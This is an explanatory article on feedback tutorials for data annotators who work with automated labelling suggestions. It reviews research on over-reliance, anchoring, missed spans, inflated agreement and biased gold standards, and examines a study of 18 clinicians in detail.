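# Feedback tutorials for annotators who work with automated labelling suggestions

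## What a feedback tutorial is and what it is meant to teach

A feedback tutorial is a set of practice rounds for people who label data with software that suggests labels. The trainee labels an item with the suggestions switched on and then sees how the result differs from the correct answer. The tutorial is one form of onboarding, which is any training people get before they start working with an AI system. Annotators need it because some suggestions are wrong, and people often accept them even when they could easily spot the mistake.

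Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, recorded a case of this among clinicians who were labelling hospital notes. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software had filled in the label "persistence", which in the medical vocabulary means mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, although all of them had completed a feedback tutorial before they began. Presumably none of them thought the doctor meant perseverance. The screen showed the concept's category, and clicking a button would have brought up the definition, but none of the ten clicked it.

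### Annotation, suggestions and gold standards

Annotation means marking data, such as a passage of text or an image, with labels that describe its content. In text, the annotator usually has to decide which stretch of words to mark (the span) and which label to give it. In one example sentence from Levy and colleagues, "carbo" is shorthand for the drug carboplatin and "TNBC" for triple-negative breast cancer. The annotator has to recognize that "carbo" should be marked, then find carboplatin in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

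Software can make suggestions at either point. With label recommendation, the annotator selects "carbo" and the platform lists ten candidate labels. The annotator picks one or searches for something better. With pre-annotation, "TNBC" is already boxed and labelled when the annotator opens the note, and the annotator can accept, change or delete the annotation. Pre-annotation software chooses both the text and the label before the annotator sees the note, whereas a recommendation comes only after the annotator has decided that there is something to label.

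Scoring any of this requires a gold standard, a set of reference answers usually agreed by experts. In *Digital Registrar*, a study of cancer pathology reports, two pathologists each edited a language model's draft annotation, and a third, senior pathologist settled their disagreements. Gold standards are made by people and have gaps, and Levy and colleagues had to add to theirs whenever a clinician found a correct label that it lacked.

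### The loop and its two aims

Suppose the sentence about the cough is a practice item. The annotator labels it in the usual interface, with the same kinds of suggestions as in real work. The platform then shows the finished annotations next to the gold ones, gives a score, and goes through the differences one at a time. The annotator learns that "persistence" was wrong and what should have replaced it, and can try to do better on the next item.

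Levy and colleagues' tutorial is meant to familiarise people with the task and the platform. It is also meant to let them form a mental model of the automated features, or a working idea of when the software is right or wrong.

Some annotator training rightly has only the first aim. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models draw conclusions from medical studies, people scored machine-written conclusions from 0 to 5. They first practised on gold-standard examples with the correct scores and highlighted justifications. They then did the scoring without automated suggestions, so they didn't need a mental model of a suggestion tool.

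Annotators who work with automated suggestions need to know more than the labelling rules. The ten clinicians in the clinical study had all completed at least two years of medical school, so they knew what a persistent cough is, but they had no reason to look twice at a suggested label. A clinical note can contain more than a hundred things to label, and few people check that many filled-in labels with equal care. Annotators need some idea of where the software fails so that they can focus on those labels.

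The limited data support the same conclusion. Most of the clinicians accepted between 10 and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. The first had scored below average for their group in an earlier stage of the study, and the second had scored above average for theirs. Two people prove little, and a study of 18 participants could easily miss a modest link between skill and accepting wrong labels. Still, the 58% would be hard to explain if skill at the task brought good judgement of the software.

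A good sense of the software also cannot replace knowledge of the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the proposed figures themselves and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors that were simply misspelt numbers, but only 31% of those that required understanding the annotation rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the proposed figure was right, but workers had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly. Ignorance of the rules thus led people to accept wrong figures and reject a correct one. Knowing that the software struggled with such tables would have made them more suspicious, but would not have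 helped them work out the right figure.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the annotator accepts it or doesn't, which makes four outcomes.

| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The annotator rejects or ignores it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

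The cough belongs in the upper right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. Beck and colleagues call over-reliance "undercorrection" and under-reliance "overcorrection", because their annotators were correcting proposals. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the older terms "misuse", for relying on automation inappropriately, and "disuse", for rejecting what it can do.

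Appropriate reliance means telling right suggestions from wrong ones, case by case, and acting accordingly. An annotator can get a high count in the two "appropriate" cells without doing this. If the software gets 85 labels out of 100 right and an annotator accepts them all unread, 85 of the annotator's responses will fall in an appropriate cell. Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance. Whoever scores a tutorial therefore has to look at the two columns separately.

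The table also covers only what the annotator does with the suggestion, not which label they choose instead. Someone may reject "persistence" and replace it with another wrong label. The scheme fits recommendation lists only loosely, because a list has to count as "right" if the correct label is among its ten, and the annotator can still pick a wrong one.

People often say trust when they mean reliance. Trust is an attitude, an expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can count. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where automation is too complex for a person to understand completely. Attitude and behaviour were also linked in the emissions experiment, where the workers with the less favourable view of AI let fewer errors through but rejected more of the correct figures.

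But trust and reliance are only loosely connected. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little faith in AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet they still relied on the answers heavily. One of the clinicians showed the opposite mismatch, judging the filled-in labels to be 95% correct but accepting only around 80% of them. Asking trainees at the end of a tutorial how far they trust the suggestions takes little effort, but it measures their attitude and is a poor guide to how they will use the suggestions in their work.

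### What the software leaves out

All four cells assume that the software made a suggestion. But it can also miss something that should be marked, and the annotator may then miss it too. These omissions need separate treatment because they can be the software's most common failure. Greinacher and Horn (2018), in *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*, ran a then state-of-the-art program for finding names of people and companies on German news articles. It missed 29.8% of the names entirely and put a wrong label on a correctly marked name in only 3.1% of cases. About seven in ten of its errors were omissions. Newer models will have a different mix of errors, so anyone building a tutorial should count the errors of the system their annotators will use.

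The clearest evidence that people miss more errors when software fails to flag them than when they have no software at all comes from outside annotation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students patient scenarios that each contained one prescribing error. Without alert software, the students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the software flagged it correctly and in 77.8% when the software failed to flag it.

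The researchers told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, but the introductory video showed the alerts working properly. The faulty software also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine in the same scenario. This may have distracted the students from the real error, so the missing alert may not account for the whole difference.

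Omission is mainly a risk with pre-annotation, because with label recommendation the annotator has already found the span. Levy and colleagues looked at concepts for which the software made no suggestion. Clinicians who had suggestions elsewhere in the note marked a median of 58% of these concepts, compared with 74% for clinicians who had no suggestions.

Greinacher and Horn seem to have found the reverse. They divided 66 novices into three groups, for whom the software got 10%, 50% or 90% of the names right. Pre-annotations cut the number of missed names by 36% in the 50% group and made no significant difference in the 10% group. The two results are compatible because Greinacher and Horn counted all names together, whether or not the software had proposed them. For example, an annotator working alone might mark 80 of the 100 concepts in a note. If the software proposes 75 of the 100, the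 annotator might accept all of those and find 15 of the remaining 25, where they would have found 20 unaided. The total rises from 80 to 90, but the share found among the unproposed concepts falls from 80% to 60%. A feedback tutorial can reveal this drop if its gold standard includes the spans that the software missed and the feedback points them out.

### From accepted errors to the next model

Much annotation is done to train models, often a successor to the model that suggested the labels. If annotators accept the suggesting model's errors, those errors become training data, and the next model can learn them with more confidence than before. Levy and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both warn of this loop, but neither group trained a next model to test this.

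There is partial evidence that bad labels lead to worse models. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) corrected mistakes in OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text, and models for recognising names then performed better. That revision started from the names already marked and did not search for overlooked ones. Omissions are hard to repair afterwards because there is no label to check.

Errors that start with a suggestion are probably also worse than ordinary human slips. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot in which annotators' mistakes were more systematic with pre-annotation and closer to random without it. Ten clinicians working without a suggestion would be unlikely to all choose "persistence". When several people label the same item and the majority decides, random slips tend to cancel out, but a wrong suggestion that most of them accepted becomes the final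 label.

The same thing can happen to the answers used to grade a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign themes to quotations from conversations about vaccination. A majority of annotators agreed with about 40% of the language model GPT-4's labels when working unaided, and with 81 to 87% when they could see those labels as suggestions. The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the model's labels were correct with how many of the correct labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions in view. The themes were open to interpretation, so the unaided labels were not simply the truth, but a difference this large means that the score reflects GPT-4's influence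 on the annotators as well as its accuracy.

Experts on better-defined tasks may be less swayed by suggestions. The two pathologists in *Digital Registrar* redid 196 reports without the language model's drafts, and their agreement with each other barely changed. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, since two people can agree and both be wrong. It is still safer to have experts write a tutorial's gold answers with the suggestions switched off. Otherwise some of the software's mistakes may end up in the answer key, and the tutorial will reward annotators for accepting them.

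## How automated suggestions change what annotators write down

Annotators were correcting software output long before language models, because it saved work. The Penn Treebank team, which annotated a large collection of English text for grammar, reported in 1993 that tagging words by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags. Tagging by hand also led to an error rate about 50% higher, even though the program got 7 to 9% of its tags wrong. A tutorial should therefore address the mistakes annotators make only when they work with suggestions, rather than discourage them from using suggestions. Finding those mistakes requires comparing the same task done with and without suggestions.

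### Grammar tags and parse trees

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) made this comparison with part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Two annotators tagged 50 Penn Treebank sentences by hand. Later they tagged the same sentences again, starting from automatic tags. Half of the sentences had tags from a program that was 96.4% accurate, and the other half had tags from one that was 81.6% accurate.

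| Annotator's accuracy | By hand | With the good program | By hand | With the poor program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The weaker annotator did better with either program. The stronger one gained nothing from the good program and lost more than two points with the poor one. Fort and Sagot attributed those extra mistakes to lapses in concentration because they were so obvious, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder when working by hand. With the good program, the stronger annotator's mistakes also became more systematic, typically repeating the program's recurring error of tagging past participles as adjectives.

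The study is tiny, and two points amount to about a dozen words. But the annotators had already tagged these sentences once, which should have made the second round easier, so the stronger annotator's drop is hard to attribute to the study's design.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied more experienced annotators, five students who had completed two months of training and five months of annotation. The students tagged each word and recorded which other word it depends on and how, for instance as its subject or object. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one student worked from scratch and a second corrected the result. A third and a fourth each corrected the output of a different parsing program, the Turbo parser and the RBG parser respectively. The researchers assigned these roles at random and did not tell the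 students where a draft came from.

This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. The researchers then scored both parsers against each one by the share of words for which the parser got both the link and its type right.

| Gold standard | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, corrected | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

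The two parsers scored equally well against the human standard. Each scored six or seven points higher on a standard made by correcting its own output, enough to make it look clearly better than the other. Each also gained two or three points on the standard made from the other's output, presumably because the two parsers shared some readings.

An annotator who sides with a parser may be right, so the fifth student ranked the competing versions without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human version in 57 to 64% of disagreements. They preferred it in 74 to 85% of cases where a corrector had approved something that only one parser proposed, but were close to evenly split where both parsers had proposed it. Part of the preference may be due to two people having worked on each human version and only one on each parser version. That wouldn't easily explain why the preference was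 so much stronger when only one parser had made the proposal.

Suggestions had less influence on experts doing a harder task. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), five medical experts marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Three experts, chosen at random, received suggestions and two never did. Four education experts did the same with texts about pupils' behavioural problems, two with suggestions and two without. The model was mediocre, and the experts accepted only a little over half of its suggestions, though many of the rejected ones were wrong only in their boundaries.

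The experts with suggestions agreed with the model more than the controls did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Among the medical experts, some of this difference remained after the researchers switched the suggestions off. But experts with suggestions agreed with the controls about as well as the controls agreed with each other, and Schulz and colleagues concluded that the bias was negligible. That seems fair for this group, who had instructions to accept only what they would have marked anyway. Still, agreement among the experts was only about 0.65 before the experiment, so a small shared bias could have gone unnoticed.

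### Suggestions from language models

Suggestions had a much stronger effect when crowdworkers assigned themes to conversations about vaccination. The workers adopted most of GPT-4's labels, which changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Schroeder and colleagues found that majorities of workers gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. This moved it from one of the rarest reasons for a vaccine decision to one of the more common ones.

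The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but their results on built-in check questions did not differ significantly from those of the unaided workers.

Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with suggestions from GPT-4, compared with 54 seconds without, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions explains some of the difference. Other studies found that suggestions saved time. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small test of a tool for labelling opinions in text, suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The medical experts in the diagnosis study sped up by 35% with suggestions, but the controls also sped up by 21% as they gained experience. Suggestions probably save time mainly when they replace typing or marking. When the main work is deciding what a passage means, the annotator has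 to read both the passage and the suggestion.

The clearest evidence that suggestions can leave people worse off than no help comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of this output. The analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these sentences correctly.

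Showing workers the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to between 84 and 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, the same display lowered their accuracy to significantly below the 61.5% that unaided workers achieved. Overall, they did no better than the unaided group. Only the display of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, helped when the fact-checker was right without hurting when it was wrong.

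In a later round, when the workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate overall than working alone. This resembles what happened to Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator. A wrong suggestion does more harm to someone who would have been right unaided, so practice at the task alone may not protect them.

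Showing people a second suggested answer does not obviously solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

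Wrong answers didn't make these participants measurably worse, although they did make Jain and colleagues' workers worse. But the questions were hard, and unaided participants got only 28% of them right, so accuracy had less room to fall. The finding about order matters for label recommendation because a correct label listed second may not help much if the first one looks plausible.

### Anchoring, saved effort and unmarked text

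Anchoring means that a proposed answer pulls a person's judgement towards it, even when they think about the question. Berzak and colleagues tried to rule out approval by default by making correctors delete a symbol beside each word to approve its labels, but the corrected labels still leaned towards the parser's. People can delete a symbol without thinking, so this doesn't rule out haste. The preference for the first of two answers looks more like anchoring, because both answers were on the screen and either was easy to choose.

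Telling annotators how accurate the software is seems unlikely to do much to stop its errors from misleading them. Some of Jain and colleagues' workers saw a confidence score beside the fact-checker's verdict. The researchers had explained, reasonably, that the score could be read as the chance that the fact-checker was right. It never exceeded 62% for any of the 280 sentences, yet these workers still did worse than unaided workers when the verdict was wrong.

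Knowing the software's specific mistakes should help more, because it gives the annotator another answer to consider. An annotator who has learned that the tagger turns participles into adjectives can check whether each word tagged as an adjective is actually a participle. The parser study supports this indirectly, since the worst damage came from errors peculiar to one parser. Fort and Sagot recommended telling annotators about such biases so they could be extra careful, but did not test whether this works.

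Other wrong labels get through because correcting them takes effort. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues varied whether workers who flagged a wrong figure also had to supply the right one. Workers who had to supply corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong figures. Anchoring can't explain that difference, because the proposed figures were equally visible in both conditions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

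Knowing more about how the software performs could make annotators' corrections better or worse. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of grammar annotation for an Alsatian dialect, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that annotators adjusted their correction effort to how good the pre-annotation seemed to them. Trainees who learn only that a tagger is right 96% of the time will tend to check less and miss the four wrong tags in every hundred. Telling them that most of those errors involve participles shows them where to check carefully.

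Knowing that a program is unreliable doesn't always stop annotators from missing its errors, though. Nearly one in five of the poor program's tags was wrong. Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator almost certainly noticed this, but still missed obvious errors. A tutorial that corrects mistaken beliefs about the software can't prevent lapses caused by boredom.

The third problem is that suggestions draw annotators' attention away from unmarked text. The grammar studies can't show this because every word in them gets a tag. But Fort and Sagot cite earlier work in which annotators marking names overlooked those that the software had not marked, much as the clinicians in the previous section overlooked concepts that had not been suggested to them.

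Knowing the model's accuracy could help here if the figure reflects how much the model misses. Suppose a text contains 100 names, and the model marks 70 stretches of text, 67 of them correctly. About 96% of its suggestions are right, and an annotator who hears only that figure will probably relax. It is more useful to know that the model found 67 of the 100 names, so about a third are still unmarked. Knowing what sort of names it misses would help even more.

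Automated suggestions can also reduce omissions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a language model found several examples that annotators had overlooked. One was an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's answers only after recording their own, so the suggestions could add missed examples without influencing their first reading.

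### Agreement that comes from the software

Gold answers are expensive, so projects often judge quality by how much annotators agree with each other. This makes sense when annotators work independently, because two people who agree are more likely to be right, but automated suggestions weaken the link between agreement and accuracy.

Automated suggestions can make annotators agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose two annotators choose between two tags, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 81% of words (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. If both instead accept every suggestion from a program that is also right 90% of the time, they agree on 100% of words but are still right on only 90%. If they accept the same half of the suggestions without checking them and judge the other half themselves, they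 agree on 91% and are still right on 90%.

Agreement statistics such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for the agreement annotators would reach by chance, given how often each label occurs, but not for agreement that arises because they read the same suggestion.

Agreement also rises in real projects, usually along with some real improvement. The Penn Treebank annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's tags. They also made fewer errors, so better tagging explains some of the extra agreement, but the agreement figures don't measure how much. Five crowdworkers unanimously endorsed 8% of GPT-4's theme labels unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen, but that increase doesn't show that the labels had become more correct.

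In Schulz and colleagues' study, the education experts who received suggestions agreed with each other more than the controls did, although agreement in the two groups had been similar before. For one batch of texts, the researchers then gave each expert suggestions from a model trained on that expert's own earlier labels. Agreement among the experts with suggestions fell from between 0.76 and 0.80 to 0.72. Schulz and colleagues attribute the drop to the different models steering the experts towards different labels. The controls' agreement was also fairly low on that batch, so harder texts may account for some of the drop. Even so, it would be risky to treat high agreement among people who saw the same suggestions as proof that a tutorial had taught them well.

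### When the right label is a matter of judgement

Unlike the suggestions discussed so far, a suggested theme for a conversation often isn't clearly right or wrong. Even unaided workers reached only low to medium agreement on themes.

Some suggestions are wrong because they contradict the text or break a written rule. "Did not vaccinate" would be wrong for someone who describes getting the vaccine. Others are wrong in the weaker sense that hardly anyone would choose them unaided. To find such cases, Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label a sample of the vaccination quotations without suggestions before the main experiment, then took their check questions from the labels on which 13 or 14 agreed. A suggestion that goes against 13 out of 15 people who never saw it can reasonably be called an error.

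Suggestions can also distort the result even when each one is defensible. Each of the 15 additional "Basing decisions on data" labels may be reasonable, but together they replace the crowd's interpretation of the theme with GPT-4's. Schroeder and colleagues suspect something similar for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 score was 0.20 against the unaided labels and 0.76 against the labels made with its suggestions. Annotators can't catch this by checking items one at a time. Someone has to notice that the software uses the label more broadly or narrowly than the project intends, and decide which use is right.

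The same problem can occur in tasks that look objective. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students check 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without. The students' accuracy against the public dataset's labels was 60.4% without the classifier and 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training then regraded the images. They found 23 of the 50 too borderline to call, and they saw arthritis in 5 of the 25 knees that the dataset listed as healthy. On the 27 clear images, accuracy was 78.4% without the classifier and 80.8% with it. This gain was not significant, though a modest benefit would be hard to detect with so few images.

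The classifier had learned from the same dataset's labels, so it may well have learned their mistakes. A student who accepted "healthy" for one of those five knees would have relied on the software appropriately by the dataset's standard, but too much by the panel's. The panel's labels are also uncertain, since its members agreed only modestly before they discussed the cases. A tutorial that used one of the 23 borderline X-rays and told trainees that the suggestion was simply wrong would teach them to distrust the software over a case that the radiologists couldn't settle.

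## A feedback tutorial in use with 18 clinicians

Levy and colleagues trained 18 clinicians with a feedback tutorial, then logged how they used two kinds of automated suggestion over about eight hours of work each. This study, in which clinicians accepted "persistence", comes closest to a trial of a feedback tutorial. The researchers wanted to know how experts deal with the software's mistakes, so they gave everyone the tutorial and did not test whether it worked, but the results show which mistakes people still make after this kind of training.

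Most of the 18 clinicians were still medical students. Fourteen were in their third or fourth year, and the other four had graduated. They came from nine American institutions, and all of them had worked with clinical notes before.

### The platform and its tutorial screen

The clinicians worked in *PRAnCER*, a tool from MIT's Clinical ML research group for marking medical terms in clinical notes. One panel shows the note, with pre-annotations in outlined boxes that the annotator can accept with one click. A second panel has the recommended labels and a search bar, and a third shows the label the annotator has picked. Colours distinguish problems, procedures, devices and other types of concept.

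The recommendations came from a simple program described in *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction* (Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020). It looks up the highlighted text in a table of concept names and synonyms, then adds the concepts whose names match the words most closely. Among equally good matches, it puts the concept with the most synonyms first, on the assumption that common concepts have more names. The program uses only the highlighted words, so it cannot tell from the rest of the sentence whether "pt" stands for patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time.

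Setting up the tutorial requires a series of short texts with gold annotations. After the trainee annotates each text, the screen shows the gold annotations on the left and the trainee's on the right. Below them, it describes each difference and gives a score that counts the gold spans the trainee found and the correct labels.

The note "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc" contains five concepts. If a trainee overlooks "ia", which means that the drug goes into an artery, and labels "dc" as discharge from hospital when it means stopping the drug, they have found four of the five spans and labelled three of those correctly. The feedback describes both mistakes.

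The screen compares the trainee's answers, but not the software's suggestions, with the gold standard, so trainees have to work out for themselves which of their mistakes came from the software.

### What the clinicians practised

The clinicians needed more than medical knowledge to decide what to mark, because they had to follow rules that Agrawal and colleagues had written. These rules require annotators to mark smaller concepts inside larger ones, so "chest pain" needs three annotations: "chest", "pain" and "chest pain". In "low albumin", annotators label only "albumin", but they label "elevated WBC count" as a whole because a raised white cell count has its own medical name, leukocytosis. One note had 170 spans under these rules and 72 under an older scheme.

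Even the two annotators who produced the gold standard missed many spans. They marked 1,571 spans between them, but both marked only about 1,150 of these. Agrawal and colleagues attribute many of the differences to fatigue, since an annotator would sometimes skip a term they had already marked earlier in the same note. When both annotators marked a span, they agreed on at least one label 82.6% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between closely related labels, such as "malabsorption" and "malabsorption syndrome".

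These annotators also had label recommendations on the screen, from the same program that Levy and colleagues later used. The gold standard may therefore be biased towards the program's labels, which would hide some over-reliance. Levy and colleagues later added correct labels, but this is only a partial safeguard because it would not have removed wrong labels that were already there.

Before the first stage, each clinician had an individual 30-minute presentation on the rules and could ask questions. They then worked through eight snippets in the tutorial with the researchers present. Before the second stage, they worked through four more. Both times, clinicians practised with the version of the software they would use afterwards, and the snippets had right and wrong suggestions in about the same proportions as the real notes.

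This matching is worth copying because trainees who practise with unusually good suggestions will expect too much of the software. That may have happened in the prescribing experiment, where the introductory video showed only alerts that worked.

### Searching when the list falls short

In the first stage, the clinicians chose every span themselves and the software helped only with labels. The researchers randomly assigned five clinicians to work without recommendations, six to use the standard list and seven to use a weakened one. They weakened the list by removing the correct label for a quarter of the terms that did not exactly match a name or synonym in the vocabulary. A correct label was among the ten recommendations in 83% of cases with the standard list and 73% with the weakened one.

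Each clinician annotated three sections of notes, the first while talking aloud on a video call. The sections contained 335 gold annotations in total. The table gives the percentage of cases in which clinicians searched for a label beyond those on the list.

| | Correct label on both lists | Correct label on neither list | Correct label only on the standard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the standard list | 17% | 85% | 15% |
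| Clinicians with the weakened list | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Clinicians mostly searched when they needed to. When both lists had a correct label, they ended up with a recommended one 96% of the time. When neither list had one, all three groups found the right span and label for about half of the concepts, so a list of wrong labels did no measurable harm.

Clinicians also labelled faster with recommendations, taking a median of three seconds per span with either list and six seconds without one. Those with the standard list made 375 annotations on average, compared with 337 for those without a list, possibly because the work tired them less.

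The weakened list did lower accuracy for concepts whose correct label the researchers had removed. Clinicians using it found the right span and label for 53% of these concepts on average, compared with 76% in the other two groups. They also searched less often for these concepts than for those that neither list covered. Levy and colleagues think the clinicians had learned what the software could usually handle, so when it didn't offer a label they expected, they assumed there was no exact label or settled for a similar one. For example, a clinician might label "echo" as "ultrasonography" and never search for "echocardiogram".

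A rough calculation suggests that skipped searches explain nearly all of this loss. If clinicians with the weakened list did as well as the other groups whenever they searched, and always failed when they didn't, they would have got 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%, right, since they searched in 73% of cases. For concepts that neither list covered, they searched 82% of the time. If they had searched that often here too, they would have got about 62% right. Misplaced expectations therefore account for perhaps 7 of the 23 percentage points they lost, and a general reluctance to search accounts for most of the rest.

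No tutorial could have done much about those expectations, because the researchers chose the labels to remove at random. Missing labels made up about one in ten cases, so a tutorial with 40 concepts to label would have included around four. A trainee could learn from those four that an obvious label is sometimes missing, but not which other labels would be missing.

Real software tends to fail in more predictable ways. Agrawal and colleagues examined the ten best entries in a 2019 competition for labelling medical concepts. The highest accuracy among them was 95% on the hundred most common concepts, but only 69% on concepts absent from the training data. A tutorial can teach annotators to be careful with rare concepts.

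### Wrong labels, wrong spans and ignored flags

The second stage added pre-annotations. Levy and colleagues again assigned the clinicians at random. Three had no pre-annotations, four had the standard set, five had the standard set with a confidence flag on each label, and five had the standard set plus some boxes around text that should not be marked.

These numbers add up to 17, although the paper says all 18 clinicians took part. It also gives the number of wrongly placed boxes as 21 in one passage and 32 in another. Neither discrepancy is big enough to overturn the main findings, but in groups of three to five people, one person can noticeably shift a median.

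The standard set covered 76% of the spans in the gold standard. All of its spans and 85% of its labels were correct. Clinicians accepted over 99% of the fully correct pre-annotations. Those working without pre-annotations found and correctly labelled a median of 86% of the same concepts, so pre-annotation helped where the software was right.

The median clinician accepted wrong labels 17% of the time, and individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. Six clinicians accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, a heart problem. As with "persistence", they seem to have accepted the label for its name alone.

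Clinicians found wrong spans slightly harder to reject. The five who saw them kept 33% on average, and none kept less than 16%. Two of the five kept a box around "medical conditions. Exam", which runs from the end of one sentence into the next. Nobody in the other groups marked that text on their own. Seeing such obvious mistakes did not make these five more suspicious of the labels. Their median acceptance rate for wrong labels was 20%, which was not significantly different from the other groups' rates.

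The confidence flags made no noticeable difference to how often clinicians corrected wrong labels. About a third of the labels were flagged as low-confidence, and 70% of those were right, compared with 90% of the high-confidence labels. Of every 100 labels, then, about 10 of the 33 low-confidence ones would be wrong, and about 7 of the other 67. Checking only the low-confidence labels could have caught around 60% of the wrong ones, but clinicians said they paid little attention to the flags, even though they had been able to practise with them in the tutorial.

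Some clinicians accepted pre-annotations in less than a second, and faster workers tended to make more mistakes. The clinician who accepted the second-smallest share of wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median. A tutorial therefore also has to get people to slow down when a suggestion needs careful checking.

That would reduce the already modest time savings. Clinicians with pre-annotations took five seconds instead of seven to decide on a label when the suggestion was right, but five seconds longer than people working without them when it was wrong.

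### The concepts that nobody suggested

Agrawal and colleagues had hoped that pre-annotation would let annotators concentrate on the hardest 20 to 30% of cases. The second stage tested this, since about a quarter of the gold spans had no pre-annotation. The gap reported earlier, a median of 58% marked with pre-annotations and 74% without, appeared in the cases that pre-annotation was supposed to free people to work on.

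The 74% comes from only three people, so it is better to compare each clinician's results across the two stages. The researchers identified the first-stage concepts that would also have had no pre-annotation, and checked how many of them each person had marked. From the first stage to the second, clinicians without pre-annotations improved by 4% on average, while those with them dropped by 12%. Only one person with pre-annotations improved. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and a lack of practice is unlikely to explain it, because everyone had more experience by the second stage.

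The effect was largest for compound terms. Clinicians with pre-annotations marked a median of 31% of the compound terms that had no suggestion, compared with 64% for clinicians without pre-annotations. Everyone without pre-annotations marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening of heart failure, but only half of the clinicians with pre-annotations did. The software may well have put a box around "CHF" alone, and a partly boxed phrase can look finished. A tutorial on omissions should therefore include partly marked phrases as well as unmarked text.

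The clinicians did not notice that they were missing more. In the exit survey, all of them said that pre-annotations made it easier to mark the remaining concepts. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated," but the share of these concepts that this clinician found fell from 63% to 37%. Another said that the feature left more attention for the unmarked text, and this clinician's share went from 63% to 62%. Asking trainees whether they checked for omissions therefore does not show whether they found them.

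Accuracy in the first stage also had no significant relationship with how much people lost, although those who found many of the unsuggested concepts in that stage tended to find many in the second. Hiring better annotators would probably raise the total number of concepts found without protecting anyone from the effect of pre-annotation.

Attitude towards AI may matter more than skill. In the emissions experiment, it predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Beck and colleagues measured it with six questions at least a week before the task. Differences in attitude could help explain why the clinicians varied so much in accepting wrong labels, but the clinical study can't show whether they do.

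### Did the tutorial help?

The study had no group without the tutorial, so it cannot directly show the tutorial's effect. Isolating that effect would have required some clinicians to receive the same presentation and practice without the feedback.

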